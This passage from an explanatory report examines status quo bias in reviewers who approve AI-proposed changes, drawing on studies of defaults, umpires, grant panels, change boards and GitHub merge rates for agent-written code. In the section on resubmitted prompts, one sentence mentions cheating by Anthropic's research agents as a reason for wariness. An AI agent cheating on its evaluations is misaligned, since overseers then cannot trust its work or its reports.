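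Defaults do still sometimes have large effects, but for these reasons the 27-point average is a poor guide to their usual size. The evidence from the label experiments is stronger, because Xiao and colleagues registered their plan in advance and published the failure along with the successes.

### Why people keep what they have

Loss aversion is the best-known explanation for status quo bias. Loss-averse people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and they measure both from their current position. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist whose wine had risen in value from $10 to $200 a bottle. He would neither sell it at that price nor buy more.

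Loss aversion could lead a reviewer to keep the shop's old prompt even though the new one answers 15 more test queries correctly. Suppose the new prompt fixes 40 bad answers and spoils 25 good ones. A reviewer who counts each spoiled answer double scores the change at 40 − 50 = −10 and rejects it. If the new prompt were already in use, the same reviewer would score a switch to the old one at 25 − 80 = −55 and reject that too.

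Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubted that this fully explained the bias, because it also appeared in questions that described no gains or losses. They cited the budget, car-colour and aircraft questions. The colour result has since failed to replicate, and the budget question is a doubtful example because its status quo version presents every alternative as a cut to one programme and a rise in another. Their conclusion may still be right, but these examples support it less well than they thought.

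Gal and Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, raise the more basic objection that inertia could produce the results researchers usually credit to loss aversion. In most of these experiments, keeping the current option both avoids a loss and requires no action. A person with no clear preference has no reason to act, and so ends up with the current option without giving losses any extra weight. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues replied in 2020 that loss aversion is real but stronger under some conditions than others.

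The Ritov and Baron experiments described earlier partly separate the two ideas. Participants generally preferred inaction, which supports inertia, but they still favoured the current option when both choices required a keypress, so reluctance to act can't be the whole explanation. Gal and Rucker could answer that people without a clear preference stay with the current option even when staying takes a keypress. The car-colour result also fits their view, since people with definite tastes showed no consistent bias.

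Anticipated regret is another possible explanation. People expect to feel worse about a bad outcome if they caused it by making a change, so they avoid changing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought regret could play a part in their investment, bidding and job questions, where a person might later learn how the other choice would have turned out, and they found a bias in all three. But they also found a bias in the budget question, where nobody would ever learn what another split would have achieved, and that question gave the strongest effect in the replication. The bias therefore doesn't depend on regret, though regret may add to it. A good reason for switching also seems to make the regret milder, according to Inman and Zeelenberg (2002), cited by Xiao and colleagues.

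Defaults may sway choices because keeping them takes less effort, but the evidence for this is mixed. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how much easier each study made it to stay with the default, and the ratings did not predict the size of the effect. However, the coders worked from descriptions, and few of the studies made opting out difficult. Real institutions sometimes do. Chile, for example, began to require a notarised statement from people who did not want to be organ donors.

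Defaults may sway people more because thinking takes effort than because switching does. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments that varied how long people had to decide. Defaults that favoured an action had more influence when time was short, and little or none when people had longer. The order in which people consider the options may also matter. In an experiment by Dinner and colleagues (2011), as described in a peer review published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, participants who first had to consider the merits of the alternative showed no significant default effect.

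Finally, people may treat the default as advice from someone who may know more than they do. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects when the coders judged that a default looked like a recommendation, by about 0.32 standard deviations for each point on a scale from 0 to 2. They also cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. A simple dislike of change would not depend on trust. The evidence for this mechanism is better than the evidence for effort, but the ratings rest on two coders' reading of other researchers' designs, and the coders agreed only moderately.

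### From students to a paid reviewer

The advice explanation should apply here almost unchanged. The shop's reviewer knows that a colleague approved the current prompt, and may reasonably take this as evidence of its quality. Whether the reviewer is biased depends on how much weight the earlier approval deserves. It deserves some if the colleague tested the prompt on 500 queries but very little if they typed it in ten minutes on launch day, and the reviewer may have no way of knowing which happened. Under "adopt unless blocked", treating the default as advice could favour the new prompt, because the reviewer may take the rule as a sign that the shop trusts its agent.

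The effort of thinking should also favor the status quo when people review AI-proposed changes. Approving a change takes one click, but understanding it can take an hour, and the reviewer already understands the old prompt. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe the same imbalance among the Harvard employees, who knew their own health plan and could hardly be expected to study seven others. The results on decision time suggest that a reviewer with a free afternoon would rely on the default less than one with forty proposals waiting.

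Regret could be stronger at work than in a classroom. The students risked nothing, whereas a reviewer who approves a bad prompt may have to explain it to a manager. A reviewer who chose the current prompt also has a reason to keep it, since replacing it might look like admitting a mistake. But a paid reviewer usually has test results to cite, and a documented reason for the change may reduce both the regret and the blame.

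Loss aversion may not carry over, because the reviewer doesn't own the prompt and customers bear most of the consequences. But the way the shop presents its results could still produce it. If a report lists the 25 spoiled answers one by one and gives the 40 repaired ones only as a total, the reviewer may dwell on what would be lost, even with no attachment to the old prompt.

Reviewers are more likely to stick with the default when the evidence is unclear. If the new prompt scores much higher on a test the reviewer trusts, the reviewer has a reason to adopt it. If it wins by only 15 answers out of 500 and a rerun might reverse the result, the reviewer may have no firm preference and will probably keep the old prompt. A reviewer who was justifiably cautious would often keep it too.

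## Do experienced reviewers favour the default too?

In studies, doctors, system administrators, baseball umpires and grant reviewers have all shown some pattern that looks like favouring the default. The likely causes differ: some save effort by leaving a preset alone, some avoid the decision with the bigger consequences, and some may mark down whatever is unfamiliar. These professionals might still be harder to sway than students answering a questionnaire about an imaginary drought, because they have training and often a reputation to lose. None of the studies looked at people reviewing an AI's changes to an AI system.

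### Leaving the preset alone

When a doctor orders a drug through an electronic health record, the software may fill in the number of tablets, which the doctor can change. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a randomised trial of a 10-tablet default for opioid painkillers at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments. Across 21,331 prescriptions, the new default raised the share written for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points.

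That is far below the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices, although the outcomes aren't the same. Most of these doctors evidently had a number in mind or were already prescribing small quantities. If the larger prescriptions had reflected careful judgement about what patients needed, patients with fewer tablets might have come back more often. Patients' use of health services did not differ significantly, though the trial can't exclude a small difference.

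The doctors in this trial moved towards the new preset quantity. Any who preferred the old quantity could have typed it in, so the result is better evidence that they were saving effort, or treating the preset as advice, than that they preferred the status quo.

*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* examines prescribing in emergency care after the software stopped filling in 20 tablets and prescribers had to enter a number themselves. The quantity per prescription of one common opioid fell by 15%, a reduction of about 3,200 tablets over four months. Ritov and Baron suggested roughly this arrangement, in which people have to make a choice because doing nothing is not an option. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because doctors may have been growing more careful with opioids anyway.

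Two groups, the surgical residents (doctors in training) and the surgical advanced practice providers (such as physician assistants), showed no significant reduction. Twenty tablets may have suited their patients, though the paper presents it as more likely that the old default had shaped their habits. If so, a default can keep affecting decisions after the software stops showing it.

System administrators also choose between keeping a default and changing it, hundreds of times, because server software comes with a default for nearly every setting. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015), Xu, Jin and colleagues studied a commercial storage system with 412 settings, using records from all of the many thousands of customers on one version. For 54.1% of the settings, fewer than 1% of customers had changed the default. Only 6.1% of the settings had been changed by most customers. Smaller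 samples of users of Apache, a web server, and MySQL, a database, showed a similar pattern.

Those figures alone don't show bias, since a good default needs no changing. Support requests are more informative. Xu and colleagues looked at configuration errors in these three products and in Hadoop, which stores and processes data across many machines, and checked whether the user had entered a wrong value or had wrongly kept the default. Here are the cases in which users reported their settings:

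| Software | Errors examined | Caused by wrongly keeping a default |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | 207 | 94 (45.4%) |
| Apache | 40 | 7 (17.5%) |
| MySQL | 45 | 24 (53.3%) |
| Hadoop | 40 | 12 (30.0%) |

In one Hadoop case, the administrators left the data in its default location, a temporary directory that did not survive a restart, and lost data on a dozen machines. Most of the settings in such cases were not obscure. For nearly all of those that Xu and colleagues could check, more than 5% of users had changed the default.

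Wrongly keeping a default accounts for 137 of the 332 errors, or about 41%. But the remaining errors came from the minority of settings that people had changed, which suggests that a changed setting was more likely to cause trouble than one left alone. An administrator who doesn't understand a setting may therefore be right to leave it. However, support records miss the mildest harm from defaults, because a setting that slightly slows a server may never prompt a call.

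Xu and colleagues also found that administrators changed settings with visible effects more often than settings that control the software's internal workings. They attribute this to a lack of understanding and, on production systems, a lack of confidence, but their data can't distinguish these causes from a wish to save effort or satisfaction with the default. Anyone can picture the effect of removing the line about clarifying questions, but the shop's reviewer may be similarly reluctant to change the sampling settings, which control how varied a model's wording is.

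### Avoiding the decisive call

Saving effort can't explain much about how baseball umpires make calls, because they must call every pitch that the batter lets go by. The call is a strike if the pitch crossed a defined zone over home plate, and a ball if it didn't. A third strike puts the batter out, and a fourth ball sends him to first base. After any other call, his turn continues.

Cameras record where each pitch went. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, used these records to compare calls on pitches in the same place at different stages of a batter's turn. They had just over a million calls by 75 Major League umpires from 2009 to 2011. For a borderline pitch, one that the umpire would ordinarily call a strike half the time, the chance of a strike changed as follows:

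| Stage of the batter's turn | Chance of calling a borderline pitch a strike |
|---|---|
| Neither call would end the turn | 50% |
| A ball would end the turn (three balls) | 58% |
| A strike would end the turn (two strikes) | 31% |
| Either call would end the turn (both) | about 37% |

In the middle rows, umpires are biased against whichever call would end the batter's turn, and the bias is much stronger when that call is a third strike. They seem to be avoiding the decisive call. Overall, the biases change about 1% of calls. Almost once a game, a batter who should have been out on a third strike keeps batting.

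Green and Daniels also estimated how sure an umpire has to be before calling a third strike becomes as likely as not. The average was 64%, and even the least biased umpire needed 55%. In a simple model of the decision, an umpire with a threshold *p* acts as if

*p* / (1 − *p*) = cost of a wrong strike / cost of a wrong ball

An umpire who needs to be 64% sure before calling a third strike is treating a wrong third strike as about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong ball. The league tells umpires to judge only where the ball went, so the right threshold is 50% and any other threshold is a bias. The shop has no such rule, so if a bad prompt does more damage than a good prompt would do good, a reviewer who wants to be 64% sure before approving a prompt may have the threshold about right.

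The last row of the table doesn't fit so well. When either call ends the turn, an umpire who only wanted to avoid ending it should go back to calling strikes 50% of the time, but the actual figure barely recovers. Perhaps umpires find it harder to call a batter out than to give him a base, which would be reluctance to cause one particular outcome. Umpires are also less likely to call a strike if they called one on the previous pitch, by about 17 percentage points on a borderline pitch, which has no obvious connection to ending a turn.

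Umpires may also be using what they know about the game. Knowledge at Wharton's *Baseball bias and decision making* describes the umpires in Green's research as adjusting their calls to information they think they have. A pitcher with two strikes risks little by missing the zone to tempt the batter to swing, so an umpire who isn't sure where the ball went might reasonably guess that it missed. Guessing this way would break the league's instruction but could make the calls more accurate. This explanation doesn't account for the last row either, because a pitcher who already has three balls risks walking the batter if he misses.

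Nothing in baseball corresponds to a current configuration, so the study can't show attachment to one. It is relevant to reviewers who can do something other than approve or reject. The shop's reviewer can ask the agent for another test, which postpones the outcome just as any ball before the fourth does. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Do We Shy Away From Pivotal Calls?*, Daniels suggests that an effect found in a decision as simple as calling balls and strikes should appear elsewhere too, and the article mentions judges and doctors. This is a reasonable conjecture, and a log in which the reviewer seldom rejects anything but keeps asking for more evidence would be consistent with it.

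### Unfamiliar proposals and earlier verdicts

Evidence that professionals prefer the status quo for its own sake is thinner. The closest study of senior people looked at research grants. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran part of a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers and randomly assigned each 15 of 150 short proposals about hormone-related disease. The reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact, without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

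To measure novelty, a trained librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers counted how many keyword pairs had never appeared together in a published paper. A straight-line estimate put the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one (standard error 0.64), after adjustments for subject, length, the author's publication record and other features. This estimate uses only the 689 reviews of proposals from inside the university, because the researchers lacked those details for the rest.

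However, the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, slightly more novelty went with higher scores. If the shop's reviewer behaved like this, a modest rewording of the prompt might do well, but a complete redesign might do badly.

Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, which comes with the proposal. They argue that, after their adjustments, some other feature is unlikely to explain the result, but they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average, since many unusual ideas fail. The reviewers also had no existing project to defend and were not choosing between old and new, so even a real penalty for novelty would show distaste for the unfamiliar, which is different from a preference for the status quo. For example, a proposal to restore a prompt that the shop used two years ago would depart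 from the status quo but would not be unfamiliar.

Another experiment kept the papers the same and varied only what reviewers were told about their history. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) recruited students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, to review one machine-learning paper each. They randomly chose which reviewers would see a notice on the first page that a major conference, NeurIPS 2019, had rejected the paper. The analysis covers 133 reviews of 19 papers, and 65 of those reviews came from people who saw the notice.

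Reviewers who saw the notice scored the same papers 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They marked down quality most clearly, by 0.46 points out of 5, and were no more or less confident in their scores. Stelmakh and colleagues call the effect small but say small differences can matter at competitive conferences. At one such conference in 2012, papers averaging 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33.

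This is the closest study here to a label-swap experiment, since two groups read identical work under different labels. But the label was "rejected before", and the experiment had no current option. The 0.78-point difference also may not all be bias, because a rejection is evidence about a paper, even if weak given how often reviewers of the same paper disagree. Without an independent measure of the papers' quality, the researchers can't tell whether the notice made the scores less accurate.

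The experiment is relevant to the shop when the agent resubmits a prompt that a reviewer has already rejected. A mistaken first rejection may make a second more likely, giving the old prompt some protection unrelated to its merits. Reviewers do have some reason to be wary of repeat attempts, as the cheating by Anthropic's research agents showed.

These reviewers were novices, but real conferences also use junior reviewers. A third of the reviewers at NeurIPS in 2016 were graduate students. There is also some evidence about senior reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) in which medical-school faculty scored grant applications and then saw fake scores presented as other reviewers'. The researchers had randomly set these scores above or below each person's own. Of the faculty, 47% changed their scores, and all but one of the roughly 185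 changes went towards the fake scores. Grant panels expect their members to converge, so some may have been trying to reach agreement rather than changing their minds.

### When a board has to approve

Many companies require a senior manager or a committee outside the team, often called a change advisory board, to approve significant software changes. The default is still to hold a change unless it is approved, but the reviewer is slower. DORA, a research programme now at Google Cloud, surveys people who work in software about such practices and how well their organisations deliver software. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations required this outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. The researchers also looked for an association between formal approval and fewer failed changes, and found no evidence of one.

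The first result is less striking than it sounds, because three of the four measures DORA used to sort respondents into performance groups are measures of speed: how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, and how quickly they restore service after a failure. The fourth is the share of changes that fail. Waiting for a committee slows an organisation almost by definition, so part of the association merely restates the delay. An earlier book from the same research programme examined the measures separately. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes it as finding that outside approval correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed.

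The missing association with failures has several possible explanations. Suppose a board considers 100 changes, 10 of which would cause a failure. If it rejects 30 without being able to tell good from bad, it will on average let through 63 good changes and 7 bad ones. The failure rate among released changes is still 10%, and the board has blocked 27 good changes to stop 3 bad ones. A board that approves everything would also leave the rate at 10%. A capable board could have the same rate if its organisation's software were unusually fragile and its good decisions happened to cancel out the extra risk. DORA's survey can't distinguish these cases, and its published results don't include the number of changes the boards refused.

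A survey of this kind also cannot show that boards cause poor performance, although DORA sometimes writes as if it does. Each respondent described their organisation at a single point in time. The report notes that organisations often add approvals after problem releases, so poor performance may lead organisations to set up boards. Large or heavily regulated organisations may also have both more boards and older software. DORA controlled for industry and found little effect outside retail, but being a large enterprise made a significant difference. Respondents were recruited through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so the sample leans towards people already interested in the methods DORA recommends. A convincing test would randomly assign teams to review by a board or by a colleague.

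DORA suggests how approval boards could make things worse, and its data were consistent with this. Approvals slow releases down, so teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to break something. If the shop's reviewer looks at prompts once a month, the agent may combine a dozen edits into one proposal. The reviewer then can't easily accept the good edits without the bad, and may reasonably keep the old prompt.

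DORA's guidance for organisations, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 findings. It recommends review by a colleague during development, automated tests, and extra scrutiny only for high-risk changes. These practices would reduce the time the current version stays in place merely because nobody has reviewed the alternative, but they would do less to counter a colleague's preference for the current version.

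### Whether experience, incentives or scrutiny help

The 20-tablet default apparently influenced senior doctors at least as much as junior ones. After it disappeared, attending physicians, who have finished their training, reduced the quantities they prescribed more than residents did, in both emergency medicine and surgery. The default may have influenced both groups equally, with residents slower to drop the habit.

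Boudreau and colleagues found that grant reviewers scored proposals lower the closer the subject was to their own research, by roughly one point between the nearest and the most distant reviewers. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so this evidence is firmer than the result on novelty. Close experts probably notice more flaws. Their penalty for novelty did not differ significantly from that of other reviewers. An expert at the shop might therefore reject more of the agent's prompts than a generalist would, and be right to, without being more attached to the current prompt.

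The novice reviewers in the resubmission experiment had an incentive to do well, because good reviews would earn them an invitation to review for a leading conference. They wrote longer reviews than the conference's regular reviewers, but still gave lower scores to papers that carried a rejection notice. Because everyone in the experiment had this incentive, we don't know whether the effect would have been larger without it.

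Umpires work under more scrutiny than almost any other reviewers, with cameras checking every pitch and a crowd ready to complain. But Green and Daniels found that every umpire they studied was too reluctant to call a third strike. The bias was stronger on the roughly 2% of calls that an umpire must make at once because a runner may be about to move, which suggests a snap reaction rather than a calculated one. This agrees with White and colleagues' finding that defaults matter more when people have less time, although the stakes also differ on those calls because a runner is on base.

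Scrutiny might add to the problem if people complain more about a wrong call that ends a turn than about one that prolongs it. In a 2014 interview on the US public radio station WRVO, a journalist describing the research suggested that umpires make the safe choice to avoid criticism. He added that the league tended not to choose its most accurate umpires for big games. The shop would similarly encourage reviewers to make the safe choice if it investigated only its wrong approvals.

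Feedback on every decision may work better. *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls* (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024) analysed about three million calls by 121 umpires and found that monitoring, training and feedback improved their skill over time. An umpire who sees the ball more accurately has fewer doubtful pitches, so bias can affect fewer calls, but may be just as biased on the doubtful pitches that remain. Umpires also get unusually good feedback, because cameras show where the ball went whatever the call. The shop doesn't learn how a rejected prompt would have performed unless it tests that prompt anyway.

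## Do reviewers turn down changes because an AI wrote them?

The shop's reviewer is comparing a colleague's prompt, which is already running, with a replacement proposed by an agent. A rejection may therefore reflect a penalty for AI authorship as well as status quo bias, and anyone who wants to measure the bias needs to know how large the penalty is.

Suppose the reviewer gives a prompt credit worth *s* good answers on the 500-query test for being current, and takes *p* good answers off any prompt that an AI wrote. If both are 10, a proposed prompt needs the following lead to win approval:

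| Author of current prompt | Author of proposed prompt | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Agent | *s* + *p* = 20 answers |
| Agent | Agent | *s* = 10 answers |
| Agent | Colleague | *s* − *p* = 0 answers |

The agent's prompt leads by 15 answers, so the reviewer would reject it if it replaced a colleague's prompt but accept it if it replaced another agent's. If the shop's agents only ever propose replacing colleagues' prompts, the most the shop can learn from its log is the sum of *s* and *p*. The penalty matters less as AI writes more of the current configuration. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the merged code, many AI-proposed changes probably already replace AI-written code.

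### Acceptance rates on GitHub

The most careful comparison of acceptance rates found a lower rate for AI-generated changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests that carried a note saying Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had generated them with 567 that the same people had submitted to the same projects without such a tool. The pull requests came from 157 open-source projects on GitHub, where developers share code and review each other's changes. The projects merged 83.8% of the agent-made pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

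The contents of the pull requests might explain the gap. The developers' reputations can't, because the same developers submitted both kinds. The agent-made pull requests added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the human ones. In samples of merged pull requests, about 40% of the agent-made ones had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human ones. A reviewer could reasonably find larger changes with several purposes harder to accept, whoever wrote them.

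The recorded reasons for rejection don't show how often distrust of AI was the cause. If the projects had merged agents' pull requests at the human rate, they would have rejected 51 of them instead of 92, a difference of 41. Watanabe and colleagues counted every pull request closed without merging as rejected, including five that developers had opened only to trigger automated tests. In 11 cases the project had chosen another solution. Only one rejection came from stated distrust of AI-generated code, and in that case the contributor closed their own pull request because they had doubts about validating Claude's output. But nobody gave a reason in 59 cases, so distrust could have caused many more.

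Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that some studies of GitHub data find agents' pull requests are merged more readily than people's, while others find the opposite. Several studies of agents' work use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers analyse the data.

One such choice is whether to compare pull requests within each project or pool them all. Suppose project A merges 95% of pull requests and project B merges 60%, regardless of who wrote them. If agents send 80 of their 100 pull requests to A and people send 80 of their 100 to B, the pooled merge rates are 88% for agents and 67% for people. If agents and people swap projects, the rates swap too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites evidence that real projects differ in similar ways, with agents more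 common in larger projects and more popular projects merging agents' work less often. It recommends comparing agents with people inside the same repository.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count each pull request as human or agent work. Farrag points out that developers open many agent-written pull requests under their own accounts. A researcher who sorts by account will count these as human work, even though they probably include some of the best-supervised agent work.

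It also isn't always clear who counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for about 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's, and if not, it gets less. They show this reversal for review rates, not merge rates, but merges are hard to interpret for the same reason. When developers merge changes they asked an agent to write, that is little evidence of whether reviewers distrust AI, and some merged pull requests have had no human review.

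Watanabe and colleagues' matching avoids the pooling problem, so the gap they found, about seven percentage points, is a better starting point than a pooled rate. They studied one tool in its first two months, from February to April 2025, and newer models may have narrowed or reversed the gap.

### The same code with a different label

Experimenters can remove differences in content by showing reviewers identical code and changing only what they read about its author. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, did this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft in late 2025. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. In the accompanying message, engineers read either that the author had used AI to help generate the code or that no AI was involved. They also saw the author's job title, which was either the most junior engineering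 level or the much more senior rank of principal engineer. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so the same code appeared under every combination.

The AI label made no detectable difference. Ratings of the author's competence were 0.03 standard deviations lower with the label, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. A junior title lowered the same ratings by 0.18 standard deviations and ratings of the code itself by 0.15. Irrelevant information about an author could evidently influence these engineers, but the AI label seems not to have done so.

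Butler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues (2025) that found a clear AI penalty in code review at a large Chinese technology company. Reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, a drop of 0.31 standard deviations. Nearly all of the drop came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves, whose ratings fell by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among those who had.

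Differences in AI use could reconcile the two results. Only 41% of the Chinese company's engineers had adopted AI, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used it at least occasionally to write code. But giving a sceptical reviewer an AI tool might not remove the penalty, since people who already thought well of AI may have been the first to adopt it. The Microsoft result weakens that objection a little, because when almost everybody uses AI, the users must include some who would once have avoided it, yet no penalty appeared. But Microsoft's engineers may have been unusually favourable to AI from the start.

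Research outside software suggests that the penalty may be more persistent. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen preregistered experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing, and found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. The penalty was smaller among evaluators who favoured technology but did not disappear. But the evaluators were judging whether to trust a person, while a code reviewer can also inspect the work.

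A weakness of the Microsoft experiment is that some engineers may have missed the AI label. It was one sentence in a short message, while the job title stayed at the top of the screen with the author's name and photograph. This difference in prominence could account for part of the contrast between the two labels. Some engineers did notice the AI label. Written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews of code with the label, compared with 7 of 236 reviews without it. But the researchers did not ask every engineer directly whether they had noticed it.

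If some engineers missed the label, its measured effect would be diluted. If only half noticed it and the others behaved as if it weren't there, the drop among those who noticed would be about 0.07 rather than 0.03, and the interval would allow a drop of up to 0.26. The penalty at the Chinese company is about 0.28 on the same scale. So the experiment rules out a penalty of that size among Microsoft engineers only if at least about 46% of them noticed the label.

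### Thinking less of an author and rejecting a change

A reviewer may think less of an author and still accept the author's work. At Microsoft, the junior title lowered ratings of authors and their code, but it did not significantly change how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job. Butler and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept or reject the code, so we can't tell from the ratings whether either label would change a decision.

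*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two other experiments that did measure decisions. In the older one, Huang and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students while they reviewed pull requests that supposedly came from a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted those labeled as machine-written slightly less often. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool of the kind used before language models could write whole features, so the students may have been reacting to a reputation that current agents don't share.

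In the more recent experiment, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. They varied whether the label named a human or an AI as the author, how complex the code was, and whether the revision was correct. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

An AI label could make reviewers distrust all changes, so that they accept fewer good and bad ones, or make them check more carefully, so that they mainly accept fewer bad ones. Either effect would lower the overall acceptance rate and look like a penalty for AI authorship, so telling them apart requires testing both correct and incorrect revisions and comparing the acceptance rates for each. Tang and colleagues (2024), whom Rahman and colleagues also cite, found some evidence of closer checking in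 a laboratory study of 28 students. Telling participants that a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance at validating and repairing it.

Of these studies, the experiment by Singh and colleagues is the best guide to a decision like the shop's. It had about ten times as many participants as Huang and colleagues' study, they were developers rather than students, and they had to choose. It found no statistically supported effect of the label, which doesn't prove the label had none but makes a large, general refusal of AI work unlikely.

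None of these experiments exactly matches the shop's situation. At Microsoft the label described a person who had used AI and remained responsible for the code. The shop's agent drafts the prompt by itself, so the reviewer may have nobody to question about it or to fix it later. A reviewer who marks the proposal down for that reason is responding to a real disadvantage. But reviewers might penalize an autonomous agent only slightly more than a person who used AI, or even less, since Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted an autonomous AI agent more than a person who disclosed using AI for the same task.

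### What reviewers say they would do

When researchers ask about it directly, reviewers report a much larger difference than these decision experiments found. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries with experience of code review, of whom 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They asked how likely each person would be to accept various kinds of change without further explanation, assuming that the change had passed the project's automated tests. These are the percentages who answered "likely" or "very likely":

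| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |

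The gap is widest, at almost 33 percentage points, for reorganised code that supposedly behaves as before. Automated tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, so the reviewer has to rely heavily on the author's word. For the changes in the last three rows, hardly anyone would accept them without an explanation even from a person, so the percentages had little room to fall. The small gaps there therefore don't mean that reviewers treat AI and human authors alike on risky work. On the full five-point scale, 49% of respondents rated the AI author lower than the human for code that runs several tasks at once, and only 6% rated it higher.

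Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship because of how the questionnaire was designed. Everyone answered about human authors first, then about the same list of changes with an AI as the author. Someone who has just marked a person's cleanup as "very likely" may take the repetition as a hint that the answer ought to differ. The researchers could have checked for this by showing half the respondents the AI version first. The AI version also emphasized the need for a human explanation more, which would itself make people less willing to proceed without one. And respondents had to imagine the pull requests, so they may have pictured worse code from the AI than from the person.

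Refusing to proceed without an explanation also falls short of rejecting a change. Rahman and colleagues asked what respondents would do about newcomers' pull requests that looked like careless AI output. About 56% would ask the contributor to show that they understood the change before reviewing it, while only 13% would close pull requests that appeared to be unmodified AI output. However, in answer to another question, 13% said they now review AI-written pull requests last. Under "hold unless approved", a long enough wait would keep the current version in place even if nobody had rejected its replacement.

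Another question in the same survey, reported by Rahman and colleagues in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, comes closer to a choice between old and new. It asked about a change containing one part that is probably right but that the reviewer can't verify in the time available. If the author was human, 19.4% of respondents would block the change until they had resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% if the author was an AI. The share who would approve it and record the doubt fell from 19.8% for human authors to 5.5% for AI authors. Reviewers therefore seem more likely to keep the current version when they have doubts about an AI's work than when they have doubts about a person's. The human version of the question came first here too, so the true difference may be smaller.

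Part of that difference may be justified caution rather than prejudice. Respondents were twice as likely to stop reviewing over unclear ownership when the author was an AI (29.3% compared with 14.6%). A team takes on a real risk if it accepts a change and can't find anyone to explain it. The team could reduce that risk by naming an employee who will answer for the agent's prompts, and then see whether the rejections continue.

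The answers may also be a poor guide to behaviour, because people don't always know what influences them. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's picture while reviewing code, but only 2% said they had. Reviewers can similarly underestimate a label's influence, or state a strict policy towards AI work in a questionnaire and then forget it when the code looks fine.

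### How much of the gap the label can explain

Butler and colleagues compared the effect of their seniority label with a difference found in an earlier analysis of code review at Google, where senior engineers faced much less pushback than junior ones. They converted that difference into standard deviations and divided the label's effect by it. They concluded that the label could account for about a third of the difference, but warned that this was only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

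The same arithmetic works for Watanabe and colleagues' acceptance rates. The odds that a project merged an agent-made pull request were 475 to 92, and the odds for the others were 516 to 51, so

gap = ln[(475/92) / (516/51)] × √3/π ≈ −0.37 standard deviations

Dividing each measured label effect by this gap gives the share that the label might explain:

| Source of the label effect | Drop in competence rating | Share of the gap |
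|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues, best estimate | 0.03 | 9% |
| Butler and colleagues, largest drop in the interval | 0.13 | 35% |
| Gai and colleagues, reviewers who use AI | 0.02 | 5% |
| Gai and colleagues, all reviewers | 0.31 | 84% |
| Gai and colleagues, reviewers who don't use AI | 0.46 | 124% |

A share above 100% means that the label would be more than enough to produce the gap by itself.

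The calculation assumes that a drop in an author's rating carries over fully into rejections. This probably overstates the effect, because the junior title at Microsoft did not change hiring recommendations and Singh and colleagues found no supported effect on decisions. The calculation would understate the effect if many Microsoft engineers missed the AI label. If half of them did, the largest drop in the interval would correspond to about 70% of the gap rather than 35%. The figures also combine different companies, tools and years, and nobody knows how many of the GitHub reviewers used AI.

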